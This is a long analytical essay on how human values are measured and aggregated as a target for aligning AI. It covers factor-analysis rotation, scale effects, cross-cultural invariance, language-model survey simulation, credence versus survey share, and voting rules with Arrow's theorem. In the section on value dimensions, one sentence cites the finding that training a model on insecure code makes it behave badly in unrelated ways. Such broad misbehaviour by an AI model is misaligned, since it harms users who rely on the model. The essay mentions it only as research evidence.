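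The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one at a time, and measured how each model's behaviour changed on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity in a model's internal activity when it gave answers for or against each value was a much better predictor (0.45). They also used internal activity to regroup Huang and colleagues' 266 labels and got four groups, which they named attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity.

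That is a good reason to prefer the four groups for predicting the effects of training, but a much weaker reason to use them for describing people, since neither grouping used information about which values the same person tends to hold. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) comes closer to using that information by clustering people instead of values. It sorted World Values Survey respondents into five "archetypes". The rarest covers about 10.5% of people and combines high stimulation, power and self-direction. But the paper described each respondent by Schwartz's ten value types before clustering, so Schwartz's choice of axes still shaped the result.

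### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the standard statistical method for finding axes in questionnaire data. It starts from the correlations between questions. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another, the analyst supposes that a hidden quantity, called a factor, influences both answers. With two factors, the model for a person's answer to one question is

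answer = μ + l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + ε

Here μ is the average answer to that question, F₁ and F₂ are the person's scores on the two factors, and ε is whatever the factors don't explain. The loadings l₁ and l₂ measure how strongly the answer depends on each factor. The analyst decides how many factors to allow, and a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The analyst then names each factor after reading the questions with large loadings on it.

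Suppose a questionnaire has two questions about helping relatives and two about helping strangers. The table gives two sets of loadings for the same answers.

| Question | Family | Strangers | Care in general | Family over strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support relatives with money | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| Look after ageing parents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.707 | 0.424 |
| Give to people abroad | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.707 | −0.424 |
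| Stop to help a stranger | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.707 | −0.424 |

The columns "Family" and "Strangers" form one solution, and the other two columns form another. If the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the model's correlation between two questions is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For the two questions about relatives, the first solution gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second gives 0.707 × 0.707 + 0.424 × 0.424, which is also 0.68. For a question about relatives and a question about strangers, both solutions give 0.32.

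The two solutions imply the same correlations because the second is the first with its axes turned by 45 degrees. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) explains that turning the axes changes every loading but not the implied correlations. There are infinitely many possible angles, and asking more people the same questions wouldn't help choose between them, because every angle would fit the new correlations equally well too. The same problem arises when the analyst lets the factors correlate. So the answers are equally good evidence for "people vary in how much they care about family, and in how much they care about strangers" and for "people vary in how much they care, and in how far they favour their families".

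Analysts usually choose the angle that makes the factors easiest to interpret, with each question loading heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. Varimax, which *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) calls by far the most popular method, would give the family and strangers factors here. The same work cautions that factor axes are "mathematical structures and not laws of nature". Several solutions may also be about equally easy to interpret. When *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) scored rotation methods for interpretability on a classic set of 24 mental tests, five methods scored between 0.483 and 0.489, while varimax scored 0.440.

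Some results don't depend on the angle of the axes. *FactorFlow* (2026) notes that communalities, the shares of variation in each question that the factors explain, stay the same under rotation. The distances between people also stay the same, as long as the axes remain at right angles. Someone who scores 1 on both family and strangers would, after rotation, score about 1.41 on care in general and 0 on favouring family, but their position would be the same. An AI that used whole positions would lose no information, but a plot of each person's highest score would show a tie between two values before the rotation and a clear preference for care in general after it.

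Rotation also can't add anything the questionnaire left out. If it has no questions about strangers, no factor for concern about strangers will appear, however much people care about them.

### The scale of a single axis

Even when everybody agrees on an axis, the most common position on it can depend on the scale. Suppose a survey asks how many days of great happiness would make up for one day of severe suffering. Answers might range from half a day to a thousand days, so a researcher could reasonably plot them on either an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one, where each step multiplies the number of days by the same factor.

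Let p(x) be the height of the curve on the ordinary scale, so that the area under it between two amounts is the share of people who answered between them. Let y = g(x) be the same answer on a new scale, where g is an increasing function such as the logarithm, and let q(y) be the height of the new curve. Changing the scale doesn't move anyone from one side of an answer to the other, so a small interval must contain the same share of people on both scales:

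p(x) dx = q(y) dy

Dividing by dx gives the change-of-variables rule:

p(x) = q(g(x)) · g′(x)

The factor g′(x) is how much the new scale stretches the old one near x. Because this stretching varies with x, the peak of the curve can move.

For the natural logarithm, g′(x) = 1/x. If the logarithm of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the curve on the ordinary scale is proportional to (1/x) · exp(−(ln x)²/2). Its logarithm is −ln x − (ln x)²/2 plus a constant, which is largest when ln x = −1, so the most common amount is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. On the log scale, the peak is at ln x = 0, an amount of 1. The median is 1 on both scales, because an increasing function keeps the answers in the same order.

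The gap grows when people disagree more. Suppose the median answer to the happiness question is 10 days and the natural logarithms of the answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of people then answer between 1.4 and 74 days.

| Summary of the same answers | Days of happiness per day of suffering |
|---|---|
| Peak on the ordinary scale | 0.18 |
| Peak on the log scale | 10 |
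| Median | 10 |
| Mean | 74 |
| Mean, with the question reversed | 1.4 |

The first row would have an AI treat one happy day as making up for more than five days of severe suffering, although about seven in eight people said it takes more than one happy day to make up for one day of severe suffering. The last row comes from asking the reverse question, how many days of suffering one day of happiness would make up for. The mean of those answers is 0.74, which corresponds to 1.4 days of happiness per day of suffering instead of 74, even if everybody answers both questions consistently. Real answers would also include some from people who think no amount of happiness is enough. A single such answer leaves the mean undefined, but the median can still be calculated as long as fewer than half of the answers are like this.

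Bar charts have the same problem, because a researcher has to choose where each bar begins and ends. With bars one day wide, the tallest in this example covers 0 to 1 day and contains about 12% of people. With bars that each cover a tenfold range, such as 0.3 to 3 and 3 to 30, the tallest covers 3 to 30 days and contains about 43%. (If people pick from a fixed list of options, relabelling the options doesn't move the mode, but whoever wrote the list has already chosen the bars.)

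The median can withstand rescaled answers, but it can give inconsistent results when the axes are rotated. Suppose one person cares about neither family nor strangers, another scores 1 for family only, and a third scores 1 for strangers only. The median is 0 for family and 0 for strangers. If the researcher adds the two scores to measure care in general, the totals are 0, 1 and 1, so the median is 1. The mean is consistent here, at one third for each score and two thirds for the total, but it changes when someone rescales the answers.

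### Does one label mean one thing?

The examples so far have assumed that people who give the same answer mean the same thing by it. Psychologists call a version of this assumption measurement invariance, and they test whether it holds. A question is invariant across groups if people with the same underlying value tend to give the same answer, whichever group they belong to.

The tests apply the factor model in stages. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same factors in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a given increase in the value raises the answers by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance adds equal starting points, so that people with the same value score give the same average answer whichever group they belong to. If "following rules" sounds milder in one language than in another, speakers of the first language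 might rate it half a point higher for that reason alone. The loadings could still be identical, but comparing averages would show a difference in values that doesn't exist.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes studies that could separate only seven values in responses to the European Social Survey's 21 portraits, after merging neighbouring types. One of these studies established metric but not scalar invariance for the seven values, so comparing averages across countries may not be meaningful.

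That weakens the country comparisons of Witte and colleagues, who used these portraits. They corrected for each person's average rating, but this does not remove a translation effect on a single portrait. Translation seems unlikely to explain the whole gap they found between Finland and Lithuania on universalism, but without scalar invariance it is hard to know how much of the gap is real.

More specific questions seem to help. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the questionnaire for the 19 values on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Reliability here only means that people's answers to questions about the same value are correlated, so it doesn't guarantee that average scores are comparable across groups.

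Results for moral foundations are mixed. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* cites a study of 27 countries that could not establish invariance for the short questionnaire, and several studies that found some invariance between men and women or between ethnic groups. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* supports at least five foundations across 30 societies, but the loadings differ between Western and other cultures. So even if people in different cultures group moral concerns in similar ways, their scores may not be comparable.

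Invariance tests can show that something is wrong with a question but not what people had in mind when they answered it. Open-ended answers are better for that. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed responses from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who were asked to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. Coders sorted the responses using a list of values adapted from Schwartz's theory, and each response could count towards several values. Truthfulness was the most common value at 49%, followed by a mixture of helpfulness, friendship and love at 23%.

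Most of the people who asked for truthfulness used words like "factual" or "accurate". Of those who said more, some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group referred to science or peer review. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, or rejected "political correctness" if it got in the way of knowledge. An AI that follows expert consensus on a disputed topic would satisfy the people who asked for that, but it might well look like a censor to the last group.

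If each meaning of truthfulness had its own bar, the bar for people who asked for truthfulness without explaining it would still be the tallest, though possibly by a small margin. Of the 1,500 people, 729 asked for truthfulness, and a majority of them, so at least 365, gave no further detail. The runner-up had 348. The bar for unexplained truthfulness would also be the least useful to an AI, because nobody knows which meaning those people would choose.

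People can also reward something different from what they ask for. The researchers looked at 50 conversations from the same dataset and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of these responses contained at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

The category list also affected the results. The code "national security, family" covered everything from age-appropriate answers to human extinction, and reached 21%. "Social order" became a code for restrictions on what an AI will say. Two people independently coded the same responses and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because each coder was consistent but understood certain codes, including "customisation", differently from the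 other. A different coder could have produced noticeably different bars from the same responses.

### Many kinds of value, or a few dimensions?

Geoffrey Miller makes a more basic objection to any set of axes that records only how important each value is, arguing that values also differ in kind. A favourite jelly bean flavour and a Muslim's refusal to eat pork are both preferences about food, and a standard utility function represents each with a number. But most people would give up the jelly bean for a small payment, while many Muslims would find an offer of money to eat pork insulting. Kinds of value also differ in how much people exaggerate them in public and how much they change over a lifetime. Recording the kind of each value would let an AI make better guesses about cases it hasn't seen.

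Miller considers the reply that a powerful AI could work out the kinds for itself from enough data about human behaviour. He accepts that this may be possible in principle, but worries that people would have to check the result and would struggle to do so without categories they understand.

Other people in alignment discussions suspect that values have few dimensions. If so, an AI would need far fewer examples to learn them. There is some evidence for their view. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that a relatively small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. Liu and colleagues discuss the finding that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. That would make sense if models represent good and bad conduct along a small number of directions.

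The evidence from language models is weaker than it looks, because a direction for goodness could be simple to find and still depend on a very complicated understanding of what is good. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but one number would not explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

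The evidence about people is stronger, but it concerns differences between them. Factor analysis builds axes from variation in survey answers, so it can't build one from a question that everyone answers the same way. Nearly everyone objects to being tortured, so that objection would hardly appear in the axes, though it is among the most important things an AI could know about people. A handful of axes might describe fairly well how people differ but leave out most of what they have in common.

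Understood this way, a few dimensions may be enough for comparing people even if Miller is right that the numbers don't show how each value works. His claim can be tested. If he is right, two people who rate a food rule as equally important, one for religious reasons and the other for taste, should respond differently to an offer of money to break it. If they didn't, the extra categories would add little. Miller's examples make it fairly plausible that they would respond differently. That would be a problem for a plot used as an alignment target, which has to guide trade-offs, but less of a problem for one that only describes which values people rate highly.

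### What helps

Researchers still have to make choices about the axes when an algorithm finds them, as the clustering and rotation examples show. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) adds that methods that build categories from data can reproduce the cultural biases in that data, and calls for checks on whether their results are stable. Using the finest possible categories doesn't work either. The plot of human values in Claude conversations used categories nearly that fine, and it was almost flat.

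A better approach is to sort the same answers under several reasonable taxonomies and see which results hold in all of them. In the toy plot, "care is the most common value" fails this test. A result like the low average rating for power is more likely to pass, though a researcher would still have to check what happens when power is split into control over people and control over resources. Three variations on Schwartz's theory would be a weak test, so at least one taxonomy should have a different starting point, such as morality as cooperation.

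The tools for this exist. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* rebuilds Schwartz's categories from answers to Rokeach's questionnaire, so researchers can describe the same people under either system. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, map texts from four theories, including Schwartz's values and moral foundations, into a shared space with 274 reference points. They also found that when different language models rated how strongly a text supported or opposed a value, the models disagreed on the direction 48% of the time. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. That is still high, so anyone who re-sorts answers with a language model should do so with several.

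Researchers can also compare taxonomies by how well they predict behaviour. Hanel tried to compare seven value models this way with 271 psychology students, but four of the questionnaires were too unreliable to include. Among the other three, the questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values best predicted helping others, mental health and environmentally friendly behaviour. Predictive accuracy is a sensible standard for describing people's values but a less obvious one for setting an AI's target, because the categories that best predict what people do are not necessarily the ones that matter most to them. An AI can also use decision rules that are less sensitive than a simple count to how values are split into categories.

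Researchers can take two easy precautions. They can fix the categories and the scale before they see any counts, which stops them from choosing the version that produces their preferred winner. They can also publish the original answers, with names removed, along with the totals, because a reader who has only a total of 34 can't recover the groups of 19 and 15 behind it.

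## What does the plot lose about the people it counts?

Even when researchers agree on the categories, a bar showing that 34 people value care gives only a total. It leaves out what else those people value, how strongly they value care, what they would give up for it, when they think it matters and why they value it. Better surveys can recover some of this information, but probably not all of it.

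### Which values go together

Two towns of 100 people could each have 50 people who prize freedom and 50 who prize tradition. In one town, the same 50 people might prize both, while in the other nobody prizes both.

| | Overlapping town | Divided town |
|---|---|---|
| Prize both | 50 | 0 |
| Prize freedom only | 0 | 50 |
| Prize tradition only | 0 | 50 |
| Prize neither | 50 | 0 |
| **All who prize freedom** | 50 | 50 |
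| **All who prize tradition** | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows come from the marginal distributions, which cover one question at a time, and a plot of them looks the same for both towns. The first four rows are the joint distribution, which covers whole sets of answers. Suppose a council offers to keep paying for an old religious festival but let people stay away, and this suits people who prize both values. The offer suits 50 people in the overlapping town and nobody in the divided town, though both sides there might put up with it.

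Marginal distributions limit how large or small the share of people who hold both of two values can be. If 70% of people prize freedom and 60% prize tradition, at least 30% must prize both, because the two shares add up to 130%. At most 60% can prize both. If 95% of people hold each of two values, at least 90% hold both. So the plot loses little information about how nearly universal values overlap. It loses the most about values that roughly half the population holds, which people are more likely to argue about.

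It is risky to fill the gap with general knowledge about which people tend to hold which beliefs. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compares American survey responses with predictions from Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. Jev predicted that only 16% of the men who called their own values traditional would say that the sexes have similar abilities at work. In the survey, 56% did.

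### Accurate answers, inaccurate relationships

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model that matches the marginal distributions of survey answers also matches the relationships between answers. It uses 193 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and ten subgroups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives.

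They compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, answer like each subgroup. In persona prompting, they told the model to answer as, for example, a person born and raised in Germany. For demographic fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, which has a separate version of the model for each subgroup, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. They collected 500 answers to each question from each version.

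Fine-tuning matched the marginal distributions better than prompting did. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.198, against 0.219 for prompting, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and it came closer for eight of the ten subgroups. Prompting made the answers too uniform. For 17 of the questions, the model gave the same answer every time it responded as a liberal. The fine-tuned versions often had the opposite problem, giving answers that varied more than those of real members of the group.

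To study how answers to different questions are related, Williams and colleagues dropped 18 questions whose answers have no natural order and calculated each subgroup's average answer to each remaining question. They then correlated every pair of questions across the ten subgroups. For example, if the subgroups that care more about religion also respect authority more, the questions about religion and authority have a positive correlation. They compared the models' correlations with the human ones for single questions and for 12 broad topics.

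| | Pattern match, questions | Typical error, questions | Pattern match, topics | Typical error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human answers | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

A pattern match of 1 means that the same pairs go together in the model and in people. Prompting scored slightly higher on this measure, although fine-tuning had the smaller typical error on single questions. Both methods were much closer to the shuffled answers than to the human data. A developer who checked only the marginal distributions would have chosen fine-tuning and might not have noticed that it completely lost the relationships between topics.

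The test correlates group averages rather than individuals' answers. If half the men and half the women in each of the two towns prize freedom, and likewise for tradition, the group averages are the same in both towns, so the test could not distinguish the overlapping town from the divided one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses information and suggest simulating whole respondents instead.

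Their result also comes from one small model. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the best newer models scored about as well on correlations as a second sample of real people (0.78 against 0.73) but did worse on the distributions of answers (at most 0.90 against 0.99). So a model can also get the relationships roughly right and the marginal distributions wrong.

### Strength, trade-offs and context

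Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, distinguish which side of an issue a person is on from how strongly they prefer that side. They asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policies, randomly assigning each person one of three questionnaires. Some people rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. Others did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The rest had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies. The credits needed for each policy equalled the square of the number of votes, so three votes took 9 credits and ten took all 100.

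Participants then had a chance to act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or by writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The simple ratings were reasonably good at identifying who acted. Adding importance ratings helped, and the vote budget gave the most consistent improvement. One likely reason is that a strong rating on one issue doesn't limit the ratings on others. Someone who cares deeply about abortion and someone who is only repeating their party's position can both choose the strongest answer, but under a vote budget, extra votes on abortion leave fewer for everything else.

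A plot could therefore show votes instead of people. But the budget, like ratings adjusted for each person's average, shows little about whether one person cares more about everything than another does. Cavaillé and colleagues accept that two people who spend the same number of credits may not care equally. They note that most other ways of asking have the same problem.

Importance ratings also don't show how someone would trade one value for another. Suppose two people rate freedom slightly above security. One would always give up a little freedom for a lot of security, while the other insists on some minimum of freedom no matter how much security they would gain. The plot would show identical bars for both people, even though they might disagree about a curfew.

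Some people may have no exchange rate between values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. A person might think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a small payment for choosing one should decide the choice, and for many people it presumably wouldn't. A questionnaire that requires an answer would still record an answer from these people.

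The trade-off can also change with the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people usually know how to weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, but may not know how to weigh their values in a moral dilemma. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes how a person outside alone at night starts to see their surroundings as dangerous or safe, so that a familiar route becomes unpleasant. The same person might rate security low when answering a survey at home in the afternoon. A single score either averages over such situations or reflects whichever one the respondent had in mind.

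### Reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the basis for alignment mainly because preferences leave out the reasons behind them. A preference is a ranking of options, which people reach by applying richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, and weighing the results where they can. An AI that has only the ranking can't work out how the person would want it extended to a new option.

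Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners controlled the space above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made sense because it took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. But a record that people preferred unlimited ownership, without their reasons, would not support that judgement and would only count against allowing flights.

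This objection applies less to a plot of values than to a list of preferences, because values are among the reasons people have. An AI may also have learned from text what people usually mean by a word like "freedom". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models might approximately capture the meaning of many such concepts. But the AI still couldn't learn from the plot why a particular person holds a value. Two people counted in the bar for tradition may keep the same custom for different reasons, and only one of them might drop it if circumstances changed.

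*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that most alignment research overlooks problems like these. Of the 94 papers it reviewed, 90% treated values as measurable, which it defines as convertible into data with "negligible loss of precision", and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 3% gave what anthropologists call thick descriptions, which explain values as part of the lives of the people who hold them.

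These figures probably overstate the problem in alignment research as a whole. The reviewers sampled from work that cites four influential papers about training models on human preferences, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample used preferences. The 3% figure is also rough, because pairs of reviewers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thick or thin, compared with 89% on measurability.

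The review shows what researchers assume, but it doesn't prove that values can't be measured. The study of vote budgets is fairly good evidence that some aspects of values can be, since the votes helped identify who would act. But that doesn't mean they can be measured with negligible loss. The loss may be small for someone predicting donations and large for someone deciding what landowners would accept once aeroplanes exist.

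### Three meanings of 70%

A chart with bars of 70 and 30 could mean that 70 of 100 people favour an option, that one person chooses it 70 times in 100, or that someone is 70% confident it is right. This confidence is called a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

Suppose 100 people each say which of two patients should get a kidney. If 70 of them always choose patient A and 30 always choose patient B, a survey finds a 70–30 split. If all 100 are torn and each has a 70% chance of choosing A on any given day, a survey finds roughly the same split, although nobody disagrees. Researchers can separate the two cases by asking the same people again.

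In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had just over 400 people judge pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others varied more randomly. An AI should probably ignore a change that comes from tiredness, but it may have good reason to follow one that comes from further thought.

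Confusing one person's choices with a population's can also produce a preference that nobody has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common model for inferring preferences from choices, called Boltzmann rationality. For two options it implies

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(U_A − U_B))

Here U is how much the person values each option, and β is how reliably they choose the one they value more. A 70–30 split gives a difference in value of ln(70/30)/β, or 0.85 if β is 1, which is a mild preference for A. That could reasonably describe one person who wavers, but it describes nobody in a group where 70 people strongly prefer A and 30 strongly prefer B.

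Support is also easy to confuse with credence. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) train simple AI agents to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. They define credence as degree of belief in a theory, but suggest that a designer could set it by surveying stakeholders, and describe it as the share of an imagined electorate that favours the theory.

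The share of people who support a moral claim, meaning they think it is more likely true than false, can be far from people's average credence in it. If 70 people have a credence of 0.51 in the claim and the other 30 have a credence of 0.01, support is 70% but the average credence is only 0.36. If the 70 are certain and the other 30 have a credence of 0.49, support is still 70% but the average credence is about 0.85. Even the average only describes what people believe. How confident an AI should be depends on the evidence, and people's opinions are evidence only to the extent that people are reliable judges of the question.

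Credences in rival theories must add up to 1, so, as *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes, lowering one may mean raising another. The shares of people who hold different values can add up to more than 100%, because one person can hold several values. If 70% prize freedom and 60% prize tradition, a designer could rescale the figures to 54% and 46% so that they add up to 100%. The figures would then look like credences in two competing theories, even though at least 30% of people hold both values and see no need to choose.

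A good argument should also affect an AI's credence and a survey share differently. If an AI found a decisive argument for a moral claim, its credence in that claim should rise to nearly 1. The 30 people who disagree might not be persuaded, and they would still have to live with whatever the AI did. A designer can reasonably use survey shares to give those people a say, but the reason would be fairness to them, not a 30% chance that their view is true.

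### Would a more detailed distribution help?

Someone who likes the plot could reply that researchers should record the joint distribution. This works well for overlaps between values. People in large value surveys already answer many questions each, so the information often exists and is lost only when someone plots each question separately. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate any one overlap to within about three percentage points.

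The difficulty is that the number of possible combinations doubles with each yes/no question.

| Yes/no questions | Pairs of questions | Possible sets of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 33 | 528 | 8.6 billion |

With 33 yes-or-no questions, there are more possible sets of answers than people alive. Adding context increases the number further, because asking about 10 values in five situations each takes 50 questions. Adding answer options also increases it. The 21 portraits in the European Social Survey have six options each, which allows 6²¹, or about 22 quadrillion, sets of answers.

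Researchers could record only how many people hold each pair of values, since there are far fewer pairs, but those counts don't determine how many people hold larger combinations. Suppose 50 of 100 people hold each of three values, and 25 hold each pair. Those counts would fit a population where 25 people hold all three values and the other 75 hold one each, but also one where 75 people hold exactly two and the other 25 hold none. A policy that appeals only to people who hold all three values would suit 25 people in the first case and nobody in the second.

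People's answers follow patterns, so a statistical model often needs much less data than the table suggests. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trained language models on answers to the 21 portraits. Models trained on one question at a time were fairly accurate on single questions but gave each simulated person inconsistent answers. Training on complete questionnaires from 1,000 people reduced the error in a standard measure of consistency from 0.41 to 0.07, while answers to single questions stayed as accurate. This is encouraging, but the measure only covers questions about the same value type, so it wouldn't show whether the model reproduced the relationship between people's answers about freedom and tradition.

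Using a model to fill in missing combinations also adds the model's assumptions. When Wu and Xiao had Jev complete sets of three answers, changing the order of the last two questions produced a different population in both cases they tried.

More questions help less with the other losses.

| What the plot leaves out | What a larger questionnaire could recover |
|---|---|
| Which values go together | Most of it, if the same people answer every question |
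| How strongly people hold them | How one person's concerns compare, but not reliably how two people compare |
| How people trade them off | The trade-offs in the questionnaire, where people have a settled answer |
| When they apply | The situations in the questionnaire |
| Why people hold them | The reasons people can identify and are willing to give |

Asking for reasons could still be very useful. If a survey had asked landowners in 1900 why they wanted to control the air above their land, they might have mentioned privacy, daylight and room to build. An AI with those answers could see that a plane high overhead threatens none of them. But it would work this out from how planes affect privacy, daylight and building, and knowing how many landowners gave each reason would hardly help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about storing a person's preferences as a list of comparisons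 between possible futures, or as a distribution over such comparisons. The list would take up an enormous amount of space and still give little or no guidance when a new choice came up.

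## How would an AI turn the distribution into a decision?

To get a decision from a distribution of values, someone has to add an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for combining many people's values into one ranking or decision. Different rules can give opposite results from the same data.

Suppose an AI moderates an online forum and must apply the same level of strictness to everyone. The forum's 100 members place themselves on a scale from 0 (complete freedom) to 10 (complete order), and 55 choose 2 while 45 choose 8.

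| Rule | Level the AI applies | Average distance from members' answers | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (mode) | 2 | 2.70 | 6 |
| Middle answer (median) | 2 | 2.70 | 6 |
| Mean | 4.7 | 2.97 | 3.3 |
| Halfway between the extremes | 5 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Answer of a member drawn at random | 2 (55% chance) or 8 (45% chance) | 2.97 on average | 6 |

Under the mode or the median, the 45 members who want order get nothing, just as they would if there were only five of them. The two rules can give different results when the majority's answers are more spread out. If 25 of the 55 moved from 2 to 3, the median would become 3, but the mode would become 8, because 45 people would share that answer and only 30 would share the next most common one.

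The mean gives the minority some influence, but nobody in the forum chose 4.7. Whether it is a fair compromise depends on the issue. Both sides might tolerate moderately strict rules, but a ban that moderators enforce about half the time could be worse for everybody than either extreme. Members can also shift the mean by exaggerating. If the 45 members claimed to want 10, they would raise it from 4.7 to 5.6. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which one person would honestly rate an AI's answer 3 and two others rate it 6. By reporting 0, that person can lower the mean from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. On a single scale, nobody can bring the median closer to their own view by misreporting that view.

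Drawing a member at random gives the minority influence in proportion to its size. If the AI draws once and keeps the result, there is a 45% chance that the majority loses completely. If it draws again for each post, each side sometimes gets its way, but two identical posts may get different treatment. An AI that made a million decisions a day this way would also act about once a day on a view that one person in a million holds, which could be disastrous if the decision were irreversible.

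The halfway rule protects whoever is furthest from the result, but it would give 5 even if 99 members wanted 2 and only one wanted 8.

Three of these rules are each best by a different standard. The median minimizes the average distance from people's answers, the mean minimizes the average squared distance, and the halfway rule minimizes the largest distance. To choose between them, a designer has to decide how much worse it is to disappoint one person badly than to disappoint several people slightly, and counting people's answers doesn't settle that.

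A designer can sometimes avoid making one decision for everyone by giving each member their own setting. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Separate settings would work for a filter that each member applies to their own screen, but not for rules about what anyone may post.

### Arrow's theorem

Many decisions involve options that don't lie on a single scale. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people each rank three options.

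| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A over B, so B wins.

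In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of five conditions. The rule should work whatever rankings people submit. It should produce a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. If everyone ranks A above B, the group's ranking should too. The group's order of A and B should depend only on how people order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. There should be no dictator, a person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

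| Condition given up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Works for any rankings | The median, if everyone has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it | No help when people disagree along several dimensions |
| Consistent group ranking | A majority vote on each pair | The majorities can go round in a circle |
| Unanimous preferences win | A fixed ranking that a developer writes in advance | The ranking can overrule everybody |
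| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs | Adding an option can change the order of the others |
| No dictator | Copying one person's ranking | Nobody else counts |

Relaxing consistency slightly doesn't help much, because it tends to leave a small group that can decide everything or a person with a veto. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses rankings and wants to avoid these outcomes has to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives.

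The theorem doesn't cover every kind of input or output. If people gave ratings, and a 7 from one person meant the same as a 7 from another, an AI could average the ratings and satisfy close equivalents of all five conditions. But surveys can't reliably compare the strength of two people's preferences. A random draw also falls outside the theorem, since it gives each option a chance of being chosen instead of ranking the options.

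Arrow's result rules out a perfect method of aggregation, but not aggregation itself. The toy plot records only first choices. A designer could use it to pick the most common value or to draw one at random. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs also require people's lower-ranked choices, so a survey would have to collect those too.

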